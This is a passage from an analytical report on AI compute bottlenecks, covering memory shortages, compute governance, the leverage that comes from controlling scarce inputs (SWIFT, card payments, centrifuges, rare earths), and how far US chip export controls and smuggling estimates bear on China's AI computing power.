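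The AI example gives this complaint some support, since memory, power and chips all passed the price test. Rodrik replies that people still need to set priorities when there are many constraints, and concedes that nobody can be sure of having found the right one. The method is still useful because it forces people to state their assumptions. Someone who recommends a reform must think that a particular constraint binds, and others can then ask for the evidence. This is a good reason to ask which constraint binds, but it doesn't show that the method can identify it.

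Ranking constraints also requires comparing them. Santos and Hani insist that nobody can decide whether skills are the most binding constraint by studying skills alone. Similarly, a report that thoroughly documents a shortage of AI chips hasn't shown that chips matter more than electric power unless it has examined power in the same way.

Lippolis collects some more specific criticisms. Rodriguez asks why a government should remove one constraint completely when it could halve two. The question is fair, and Hausmann and his co-authors themselves often recommend acting on several constraints. Aghion and Durlauf point out that the method can't handle cases where both supply and demand are missing. For example, a country with no AI auditors and no law requiring audits won't have high pay for auditors, because nobody is trying to hire them. The shortage would appear only after the law passed,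 which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use prices to plan a new institution.

### Market power and interested parties

High prices can also come from sellers who hold back supply. The three HBM makers also dominate DRAM, and they are earning record profits. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that manufacturers are still restricting shipments, and that industry sources expect supply from the leading ones to shrink by 30 to 50 percent over the next two to three quarters. Limited factory space alone wouldn't normally make shipments fall. The makers may be using their dominance to keep prices high, or they may be moving production to more profitable kinds of memory, as they did in late 2025.

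Bayes' formula shows how much this possibility weakens the evidence from prices. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30 percent belief that memory is the binding constraint on AI computing, and thinks a price jump is 90 percent likely if it is. Let q be the chance of a jump if it isn't. After a jump, the analyst's belief should be

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + q × 0.7)

If q is 10 percent, the belief rises to 79 percent. If q is 50 percent, because market power or panic buying would cause a jump half the time anyway, the belief rises only to 44 percent.

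The reason for a memory shortage matters little to buyers but a great deal to governments. If companies are holding back supply, a competition authority can act against them, whereas a real lack of factories calls for investment and patience. The best way to tell which is the cause is to find out whether the factories are running at full capacity.

It also helps to ask who is naming the bottleneck. Ellis is a managing director at Park Place Technologies, which maintains data-centre hardware and so stands to gain when customers keep their old servers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "quite terrible" that so much of the world's limited DRAM sits in personal computers, and met about 50 Samsung executives two days after the interview came out. Altman later said the remarks had been taken out of context. A speaker's interest is a reason to look for evidence the speaker doesn't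 control, though it doesn't make the claim false. Nieboer's argument is slightly more credible because a writer for an energy-data firm might be expected to name power as the bottleneck.

Order books should be read with the same caution. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations* reports Altman's warning that several chipmakers are planning around purchases by the same few AI companies. If three suppliers each expect to win the same order, their combined forecasts count it three times.

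Surveys have a different weakness, which is that they miss the firms a constraint put out of business. Rodrik therefore doubts the value of asking successful firms about their main problems, since these are the firms that can cope with the constraint. Hahn objects that such firms would probably still worry about it. Both could be right, because one constraint may slow existing firms while another stops new ones from starting. Surveys that ask AI researchers what limits them also miss people who never got into the field.

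### What would count against a claimed bottleneck

Rodrik advises working out which signals must be present if an explanation is true, and then looking for them. The strongest evidence against the claim that memory limits the world's AI computing would be a large increase in memory supply that left the amount of working AI computing unchanged. Unsold memory piling up, finished AI chips waiting for electricity, or a steep fall in memory prices while AI companies were still expanding as fast as they could would also count against it.

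Slower price rises wouldn't show that the DRAM shortage had ended, only that it had stopped getting much worse. According to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, TrendForce expects quarterly increases to shrink from 10–15 percent at the end of 2026 to 0–5 percent by late 2027. If those forecasts hold, DRAM will still cost 8–31 percent more at the end of 2027 than a year earlier.

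Rodrik adds that "a constant cannot explain a change." If an AI regulator has always paid badly, low pay alone can't explain why its backlog doubled this year, although it may explain why the regulator couldn't hire when the work increased. Similarly, anyone who blames delayed European AI rules on a lack of experts should be able to point to posts that stayed empty after pay went up, money spent on outside contractors, or work that sped up when new experts arrived. If the work was just as late after the experts arrived, something else was delaying it.

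## When does a scarce input give an institution leverage?

A constraint, such as slow grid connections, can bind without giving anyone power. The best-known theory of when control over a shared input does become power is Farrell and Newman's weaponised interdependence, in which a state uses other countries' reliance on a common network to watch them or shut them out.

### Why networks grow hubs

The international relations theorists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected the gaps in global networks to fill in over time, making countries depend on each other more equally. Farrell and Newman argue that most networks become more unequal as they grow. Newcomers tend to connect to organisations that already have many connections, because many services are more useful when more people use them and because well-connected organisations learn more from their dealings, which makes them better partners.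 Once nearly everyone uses the same hub, a better product isn't enough for a rival to replace it, because customers would all have to switch at about the same time.

European banks and some American competitors of what is now Citibank built SWIFT, a messaging service for banks, in the 1970s because they worried about becoming dependent on Citibank's messaging system. About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. Nearly every large bank in the world depends on it, although nobody built it to coerce anyone.

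In Farrell and Newman's theory, a state can use a hub like this only if it has physical or legal authority over the hub and domestic laws and agencies that allow it to give the necessary orders. The European Union has authority over SWIFT, which has its headquarters near Brussels, but Farrell and Newman doubt that the EU would have cut off Iranian banks without American pressure, because its decision-making is so fragmented. European privacy laws also limit how much data internet providers may store, so governments have less data to examine.

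Farrell and Newman's theory doesn't cover commodities that have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure. AI chips are a borderline case. They have few suppliers, but a chip keeps working for years, whereas a bank needs SWIFT for every payment. A government that stops the sale of new chips therefore takes nothing away from a developer who already has plenty. Rented chips are more like SWIFT, since a cloud company can cut off a customer the same day.

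### Why compute is easier to control than data or talent

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is a good target for policy because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

Compute is detectable because large AI systems need large buildings and a lot of electricity. For example, Amazon's cloud business announced a supercomputer with 20,000 H100 chips. An eight-chip Nvidia system draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 2,500 of these systems need more than 25 megawatts before cooling, storage and networking. At that rate, the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would need about 2,200 megawatts, although newer chips do more work per watt and OpenAI's are spread across many places. But finding a data centre doesn't reveal what is running inside it. To learn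 that, its owner has to monitor and report on customers, which raises privacy problems.

An input is excludable if someone can keep others from using it. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and two people can't use the same computing power at the same time. But anyone who has read a paper describing an algorithm can use the algorithm and pass it on. In the 1970s the American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

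Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds. Talent is harder to measure. Citation counts, for instance, favour older researchers and vary between fields.

The supply chain's concentration makes the other three properties more useful, because a regulator has fewer companies to deal with. New suppliers also face high barriers to entry. The machines that print the finest circuits, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

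Sastry and colleagues rate the main inputs to AI, and the trained model that comes out at the end, on all four properties:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

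These ratings are judgements, but most of them seem right. Talent is probably a worse target for governments than the excludability row suggests, because researchers have rights that chips don't. A government can refuse a visa, but it can't license every conversation between engineers. Researchers can withhold their own work, as Google employees threatened to do over a military contract, but that gives leverage to them, not to a regulator.

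The properties fit Farrell and Newman's two effects quite well. A government that can find and count chips can monitor who is building large AI systems, and one that can cut off users through a handful of suppliers can stop some of those developers. This is a strong argument that governing AI through compute is feasible, although the success of that approach depends on how badly developers need the chips and what alternatives they have.

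Control over compute also gives a regulator much more leverage over a model's training than over its later use. Sastry and colleagues point out that a single copy of a model can run on relatively little compute, so a regulator would struggle to find every copy once someone has published or stolen the model. They use this to argue for regulating development as well as use. It also seriously limits the leverage that compute provides, because a government has to act before the model leaks.

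### How concentrated is each layer?

Sastry and colleagues rated the supply of trained models as highly concentrated, but in July 2026 Akimitsu found that model use was the least concentrated layer. Akimitsu used data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, where the largest provider had 19 percent of use and no other provider reached 16 percent. OpenRouter is only one platform, and its data exclude people who go straight to a company's own chatbot, so the true concentration may be higher.

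The table extends the Herfindahl-Hirschman scores (sums of squared market shares) from the chip supply chain to models, chip design software and minerals.

| Layer | Suppliers counted | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model use | Firms | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Firms | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | Firms | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Firms | 4,174 | 2.4 |
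| Cobalt refining | Countries | 6,241 | 1.6 |
| Advanced packaging | Firms | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Rare-earth processing | Countries | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Graphite processing | Countries | 8,649 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | Countries | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | Firms | About 10,000 | 1.0 |

Minerals continue the pattern in the chip supply chain, where concentration is generally highest furthest from the user. But the table counts some inputs by firm and others by country, which can change the result completely. Akimitsu reports an index of about 490 for the organisations that developed frontier models in 2025. Nearly all of these organisations are American or Chinese, so counting by country gives a much higher index of 5,539 for the first seven months of 2026, up from 2,977 in 2023. The American and Chinese governments together might therefore be able to hold back the world's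 supply of models, though no single company could.

The concentration usually comes from industry rather than geology. China has 52 percent of the world's rare-earth reserves, but does 69 percent of the mining and 90 percent of the processing. It has almost no cobalt ore, but refines 79 percent of the world's cobalt. Akimitsu found that, for every mineral with figures on reserves, mining and refining, reserves are the least concentrated and refining the most. This matters for leverage because other countries can build refineries, but they can't create ore.

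The index leaves out how quickly other suppliers could grow. In several rows it is the square of the leader's share. For example, China's 79 percent of cobalt refining gives a score of 6,241, with nothing added for the other 21 percent. The score would be the same whether those smaller refiners needed one year or ten to double their output, even though China would have far less leverage if they needed only one.

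Substitutes matter even more. Cobalt refining and rare-earth processing are both very concentrated, but lithium iron phosphate batteries contain no cobalt, and their share of the electric-car battery market rose from about 10 percent in 2020 to more than 55 percent in 2025. By contrast, the usual magnet without rare earths is about a tenth as strong as a neodymium magnet. Cutting off rare earths can therefore stop a factory, while cutting off cobalt will inconvenience battery makers. Some substitutes don't help because the same country controls them. For example, China makes 91 to 94 percent of battery-grade synthetic graphite, an even higher share than it has of mined graphite.

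Akimitsu also shows why a supplier of minerals gains more power by stopping sales than by raising prices. The effect of a small price rise on the cost of a product is

percentage rise in product cost ≈ θ × percentage rise in input price

where θ is the input's share of the product's cost. Suppose a mineral makes up a thousandth of the cost of a chip. Even if its price rises tenfold, the chip costs only 0.9 percent more. But if the mineral isn't available at all, there is no chip. The same arithmetic suggests a defence, since a chip maker can afford to keep a large stock of something so cheap.

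### SWIFT and Iran

Governments used SWIFT to monitor payments well before they used it to block any. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that works against money laundering, asked SWIFT for its records, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury concluded that it could subpoena the records, and SWIFT found it hard to refuse because it kept a full copy in Virginia. The Treasury then secretly used the records to trace terrorist finance. When the programme became public, some European politicians objected, but Farrell and Newman report that the dominant coalition in the EU quietly accepted it as long as the United States shared what it learned. The European Commission still called the programme important in 2017.

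Cutting Iran off from SWIFT was a bigger step. In 2010, 19 Iranian banks and another 25 institutions used SWIFT. In early 2012 an American campaign group pressed SWIFT to expel them, and a Senate committee backed a measure that would have let the government punish SWIFT if it didn't. The EU then banned financial messaging services for the Iranian banks it had sanctioned, and in March SWIFT disconnected them. Regaining access was one of Iran's main aims in the nuclear talks, and the 2015 agreement included it.

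The leverage from the SWIFT ban lasted about three years. It ended because the governments that held it traded it for an agreement they wanted, not because Iran had found a way around the ban. But the ban was one of many sanctions, so nobody can say how much of the agreement was due to it. The best evidence that it mattered is how hard Iranian negotiators worked to get it lifted.

In 2018 the United States left the agreement and threatened to bring back the restrictions, this time against European opposition. SWIFT removed important Iranian banks anyway, saying it wanted to protect the stability of the financial system. Farrell and Newman had expected the United States to struggle to act alone against a European organisation, so allied agreement was less necessary than their theory suggests.

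The lack of agreement did lead European governments to look for ways around American pressure. Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, began to talk about independent European payment channels, and in 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up a company called INSTEX to handle trade with Iran. It completed a single transaction before its owners closed it in 2023. Even large European countries with a strong reason to escape American pressure failed to do so, which shows how hard some hubs are to replace.

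### Card payments for spam-advertised goods

In the early 2010s, much of the world's spam advertised counterfeit drugs and pirated software. Police and internet companies tried to shut down the websites, but a seller could replace a blocked web address within minutes for a few dollars. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) examined a more promising target, the banks that handled the sellers' payments. Their earlier work had found that three banks handled payments for over 95 percent of the spam they studied. There are thousands of banks, but few will knowingly accept such risky customers. A seller who lost one could spend weeks finding another and forfeit hundreds of thousands of dollars that the bank had held back to cover refunds.

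An investigator bought something from the website, and the card records showed which bank had received the money. The company whose brand the seller was copying then complained to Visa or MasterCard, which could fine the bank or ultimately stop it from serving merchants. A complaint in the United States could get an account closed in Azerbaijan or Latvia because the banks had agreed by contract to follow the card networks' rules.

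McCoy and colleagues tried to place 676 orders with 40 sales programmes over about two years. Thirty banks processed the 429 orders that went through. The researchers also obtained data on about 170 complaints, and nearly every account that drew one disappeared within 30 days.

What happened next was more mixed. The table shows what the researchers found when they next ordered from a programme after one of its accounts had gone out of use:

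| Next order | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 11% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks, which was expensive, but they had much less effect on whether the sellers stayed in business, at least by this measure. The pirated-software trade was the exception. From November 2011, one large software maker targeted every programme, complaining about each new account as it appeared. Of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints, 6 were followed by no further successful order, compared with 4 of 32 for drugs. These numbers are small, but the sellers' own messages also suggest that the trade was in decline. One member of a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's name for pirated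 software.

The drug sellers were richer and better organised, and they adapted. Some telephoned customers to check that they were real or asked for a photo of an identity card. This kept investigators out but drove away genuine buyers, and one marketer complained that only about 10 percent of orders were being completed. Others told the bank that they sold groceries or cosmetics. The share of drug payments with a false description rose from about 10 percent in 2010 to around 70 percent by mid-2012. Two software programmes stopped selling the complaining company's products but kept pirating those of other companies, since only the owner of a brand could complain.

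McCoy (2016) told a security conference that rogue payment processors had built systems to detect test purchases and were sharing blacklists of suspected investigators. The card networks could still close any account they knew about, but the sellers were interfering with the weaker part of the method, identifying which accounts to close.

### Gas centrifuges

Making a uranium bomb requires enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. In the early nuclear age, this took enormous factories. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes the nuclear scientist R. Scott Kemp as saying that enrichment consumed nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A country that couldn't build such a plant or get help with one couldn't make a bomb this way, so the countries that had the technology could hope to stop the rest by refusing to share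 it.

The gas centrifuge, which separates isotopes by spinning uranium gas very fast, changed this in the 1960s. According to Kemp, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that would produce enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that institutions that try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling technology are no longer adequate. Kemp studies the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and concludes that nearly every state could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that fourteen countries had done so with very modest technical and human resources, and that access to the technology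 had stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s.

The leverage lasted roughly three decades. It ended because the engineering ability of ordinary countries kept improving while the technology needed for a bomb stayed the same, until the controls no longer covered anything essential. No particular use of the leverage provoked other countries into finding a way around the controls.

Kemp's history is strong evidence that supply controls cannot prevent a determined country from enriching uranium. It is weaker evidence that the controls are useless, since a ten-year delay may be very valuable. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could apparently make the material, which supports Kemp's recommendation that governments give more attention to why countries want a bomb.

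AI chips, unlike centrifuges, keep improving, so a country that learns to make the chips of 2020 is still behind in 2026. If the purpose of a control is to stay ahead of a rival, the leverage can last as long as the leader keeps improving its chips. But if the purpose is to stop anyone from building a system with a particular dangerous ability, AI chips are much more like centrifuges, because that ability will need less and less computing power as methods improve.

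### Chinese rare earths

Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets and many other products. In 2010 China mined about 97 percent of the world's supply and was already cutting its export quotas. That September, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near disputed islands, shipments to Japan largely stopped for about two months. China denied that it had ordered an embargo. Japan released the captain the same month, though it isn't clear how much the halt in shipments influenced that decision.

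Prices of several rare earths rose about tenfold by the middle of 2011. In response, mines opened or expanded in Australia and the United States, and manufacturers learned to use less. Akimitsu reports that rare-earth use per unit is now almost 30 percent below its 2010 level. The World Trade Organization ruled against China's quotas in 2014, and China dropped them the next year.

In this case, leverage seems to have undermined itself only temporarily. Prices had collapsed, and the company that had reopened the main American mine went bankrupt in 2015. Akimitsu's index for rare-earth mining rose from 3,768 in 2020 to 5,054 in 2025, which means production was becoming more concentrated again. The new mines had also done little to reduce China's share of processing, which is still 90 percent.

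By 2025 China was therefore in a strong position. In April, in response to American tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within weeks some carmakers had to stop production lines for lack of magnets. At the end of September the United States extended its export blacklist, an important part of its chip controls, to companies at least half owned by those already on it. Ten days later China announced much wider restrictions, which also covered some foreign products containing Chinese rare earths and singled out uses in advanced chips. After the two presidents met on 30 October, each side suspended its latest restrictions for a year.

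China had likewise banned gallium sales to the United States in December 2024, one day after a new round of American chip controls. In both cases, a country short of one input retaliated by using its control of another. Looking only at chips therefore overstates American leverage, because Washington has to consider what it would lose in return.

### What makes leverage last

Having few suppliers helped in every one of these cases, but the time needed to build a substitute explains much better why leverage lasted for years in some and months in others. A spammer could replace a web address in minutes and a bank in weeks. Replacing China's rare-earth refineries will take years, and Europe never replaced SWIFT. An institution can estimate how long its leverage will last by working out how long a well-funded opponent would need to manage without the input.

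Clear authority over the supplier also matters, but an institution can have it without owning the supplier or even being in the same country. The United States reached SWIFT through a data centre in Virginia and the threat of sanctions, and Visa reached foreign banks through contracts. Authority is harder to keep when several governments share it. The most advanced chips depend on a Dutch company and a Taiwanese one, so American chip controls work best when the Dutch and Taiwanese governments cooperate. If they don't, the United States can still apply pressure, but doing so gives its allies a reason to look for other suppliers.

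That is also the main argument for restraint. Buying from a second source usually costs more, and a buyer will think it worthwhile if

p × L > c

where p is the chance of being cut off in a given year, L is the loss if that happens, and c is the yearly extra cost of the alternative. If a cut-off would cost a company $1 billion and the alternative costs $50 million a year, the company should switch once it thinks the chance is above 5 percent. A supplier that has never refused anyone may seem much safer than that. When it cuts off one customer, all the others have to think again, including the friendly ones. Farrell and Newman mention an early example: before the First World War Britain dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by developing wireless.

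But the formula often understates how hard it is to get around a bottleneck. Akimitsu points out that nobody will finance a new refinery unless it is sure of both raw material and customers, and an established supplier can cut its prices until the newcomer fails. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped making gallium when cheaper Chinese metal appeared. So a supplier can restrict exports one year and win back its customers with low prices later, unless governments guarantee the newcomers a minimum price. Since China introduced export controls in 2023, companies have announced plans to recover gallium in at least six countries. Whether those plants survive a fall in the price will be a good test of how much the controls harmed China.

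An institution's leverage also depends on whether the other side believes its offer to restore access. Iran had a reason to negotiate in 2015 because it expected to get its banks back into SWIFT. After 2018 it had less reason to trust a similar offer. If the other side expects to be excluded permanently, it has nothing to gain by conceding and may as well spend its money on a substitute.

Monitoring people usually gives them less reason to leave than cutting them off, because most of them lose very little by being monitored. The American government read SWIFT's records for more than fifteen years, and European governments came to value the results. A register of large chip purchases might last for a similar reason. But the spammers worked hard to hide once they realised that they would lose their bank account after a test purchase, and AI developers would have the same incentive to hide if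 registering their chips often led to losing them.

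## How far have chip export controls limited China's computing power?

The US export controls meant to keep advanced AI chips from China are the biggest current test of the leverage argument. The controls have made such chips scarce there, and Chinese factories are far from replacing them. But Chinese companies rent chips in other countries and buy smuggled ones. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that renting supplies 24 percent of China's AI computing power and smuggling 22 percent, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint. It is harder to estimate how much computing power China would have without the controls.

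### Four years of changing rules

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, has rewritten its chip rules repeatedly since 2022. The table draws on Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, the bureau's *News and Updates* page and, for the H20 chip, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad restrictions on advanced AI chips for China |
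| October 2023 | Tighter limits, to catch chips designed to fall just below the old ones; new restrictions on the Middle East and on Chinese companies' operations abroad |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | A worldwide licence requirement, which the Trump administration shelved in May, two days before companies had to comply |
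| April 2025 | A licence requirement for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had developed to comply with earlier rules; Washington lifted the restriction in July |
| December 2025 | President Trump's decision to allow sales of the more powerful H200, with a formal rule in January 2026 |
| November 2026 | Licences for foreign data centres that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, and for chip exports to five more countries |

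The hardware controls focused on processors at first. They did not cover memory until the December 2024 rule, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains.

Before 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse a licence to export a chip like the H200 to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with a case-by-case review for chips below a certain speed and memory bandwidth. The exporter has to show that the sale won't delay any American customer's order. Total shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory has to test the chips first. From December 2025 to May 2026 the government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to licensing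 data that a House committee released and Reuters reported.

The rule of 19 November 2026 covers remote access, meaning renting computing power over a network from chips in another country. Its stated aim, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), is to "prevent certain foreign actors from leveraging advanced computing power based on U.S. technology". The October 2023 rule had already barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if they were "for" a company headquartered in China, but it was unclear whether this covered chips that a Malaysian data centre bought itself and rented to a Chinese customer. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand then fell in China and rose in its neighbours, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

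Anyone who knowingly supplies controlled chips to such a data centre now needs a licence if the centre gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a measure of speed that also takes account of the precision of the calculations. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the threshold at roughly 760 H100 chips. A data centre also needs permission if it later starts to rent existing chips to Chinese companies on this scale (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Those that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence (Lin, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*). The rule exempts systems that only recommend things like videos or products.

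The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the American government thinks chips sent there are especially likely to end up in China. Sales to buyers with American headquarters don't need a licence, provided the exporter reports them.

### Huawei's shortage of memory

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, so its output is a good guide to how well China can replace American ones. Epoch AI estimates this output by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each. It bases the number of chips on how many each source of memory could equip in 2026.

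| Huawei chip | Where the memory comes from | Estimated number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, cheaper memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The total of 1.5 million matches what Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. Because the chips are slow, they are equivalent to only 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, each about a seventh as fast, so it has less than 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, the share is only 6 percent.

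Only 240,000 of Huawei's chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each is equivalent to about half an H100, so together they provide roughly 120,000 H100-equivalents. The rest of Huawei's output depends on foreign HBM or on slower memory, which makes a chip less useful for tasks that must read a lot of data quickly.

Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the December 2024 controls took effect, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects them to use up this stockpile in 2026. If so, the control on memory sales will have taken about two years to have its full effect. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than it makes now from all its sources.

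China's memory makers are expanding quickly. Epoch AI relies on a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will start processing 100,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. But many of these wafers may not yield working memory. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that CXMT can use only a fifth of its HBM3 output, a type of memory that South Korean firms began shipping in 2022.

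H100-equivalents measure theoretical speed, so they probably overstate what Huawei's chips can do in practice. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, and when the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete the run even with on-site help from Huawei's engineers. But running a model often depends more on memory bandwidth than on speed, and Huawei does better on that measure. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output measured by bandwidth would rise from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028.

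### How the bottleneck moves

Epoch AI also breaks down the gap in computing power between Nvidia and Huawei, assuming Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. Nvidia has more usable memory and gets more computing power from each gigabyte. Multiplying these two advantages gives the total gap.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
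| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

If Huawei had as much memory as Nvidia in 2026, Nvidia would have only 2.7 times as much computing power. With equal memory in 2028, Nvidia would have 9 times as much, because Huawei's chips would provide much less computing power per gigabyte. The bottleneck is moving from memory toward chip performance, but memory will still matter in 2028, when Nvidia's advantage in memory will be slightly larger than its advantage in computing power per gigabyte.

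How much extra memory would help Huawei also depends on the goal. Epoch AI considers an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese firms supply to it that year, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Huawei's output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, almost exactly in proportion to its memory supply. The smuggling would do much less to help Huawei catch up with Nvidia, since Huawei would still produce only 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

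The chips are weak mainly because an older control keeps the most advanced lithography machines from SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's processors. Without them, SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce such machines until after 2030. Huawei can partly make up for this by putting more silicon in each package, but Nvidia is doing the same with better silicon. An official who looked only at 2026 might conclude that lithography controls weren't the binding constraint and trade them away. The controls would then be gone just as memory became easier to get.

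Epoch AI thinks Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory. That would be less than a fifth of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028, but more than half of Nvidia's 2026 output. So the controls could keep China behind but still let it reach a fixed level of computing power that Washington considers dangerous.

### How many chips do smugglers bring in?

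Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total at the time. The 90 percent interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Since nobody records smuggled chips, Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways.

The first calculation starts with indictments and press investigations, which describe smuggling schemes involving about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then increased it to account for undiscovered schemes. It assumed that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion. Its median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

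The second calculation starts with sellers inside China, dozens of whom journalists had found. Epoch AI multiplied the estimated number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the estimated number of chips each one sold, which ranged very widely (about 200 to 12,000 a year). It then added an allowance for buyers who don't use these sellers and arrived at a median of 700,000.

The rough agreement between the two methods is less reassuring than it seems. Two cases account for 89 percent of the missing computing power in the first calculation. One is an alleged scheme by people at the server maker Supermicro to divert $2.5 billion of equipment, although the indictment explicitly alleges only that servers worth $510 million reached China. The other is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that seems to have about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. If the missing Megaspeed chips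 were found in a warehouse, the first estimate would fall a lot. The assumed detection rate matters even more. If 10 percent of smuggling were detected, 300,000 known chips would imply 3 million in total, but if 80 percent were detected, they would imply only 375,000. Epoch AI also averaged the two estimates, which makes the final interval narrower than either original.

Trade records provide a separate check on estimates of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the difference as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. This makes it hard to believe that smuggling is trivial, but it doesn't help much in determining whether half a million chips were smuggled or a million.

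Figures for 2026 are based on even less evidence. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports that, in one calculation, the Institute for Progress assumed smugglers would take 4 percent of the chips American companies planned to make that year, or 276,000 chips.

The H20 ban shows how smuggling responds when a legal source closes. Between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the ban in April 2025, China imported H20s worth about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or perhaps 40,000 to 55,000 a quarter. During the roughly three-month ban, the Financial Times found more than $1 billion of smuggled chips on sale, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. By this measure, the black market sold about as much computing power as the ban had removed. Some of that smuggling would have happened anyway, and counting in H100-equivalents undervalues the H20,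 whose strength is its memory. Even so, estimates of the effect of closing one route should allow for greater use of the others.

### Why estimates of China's total differ

The Institute for Progress put China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in October 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Epoch AI's smuggling study implies only about 2 million at the end of 2025, but it excludes chips rented abroad. Without those, the institute's figure falls to about 3.5 million. Most of the remaining difference could be ten months of growth, during which Huawei alone probably added more than half a million.

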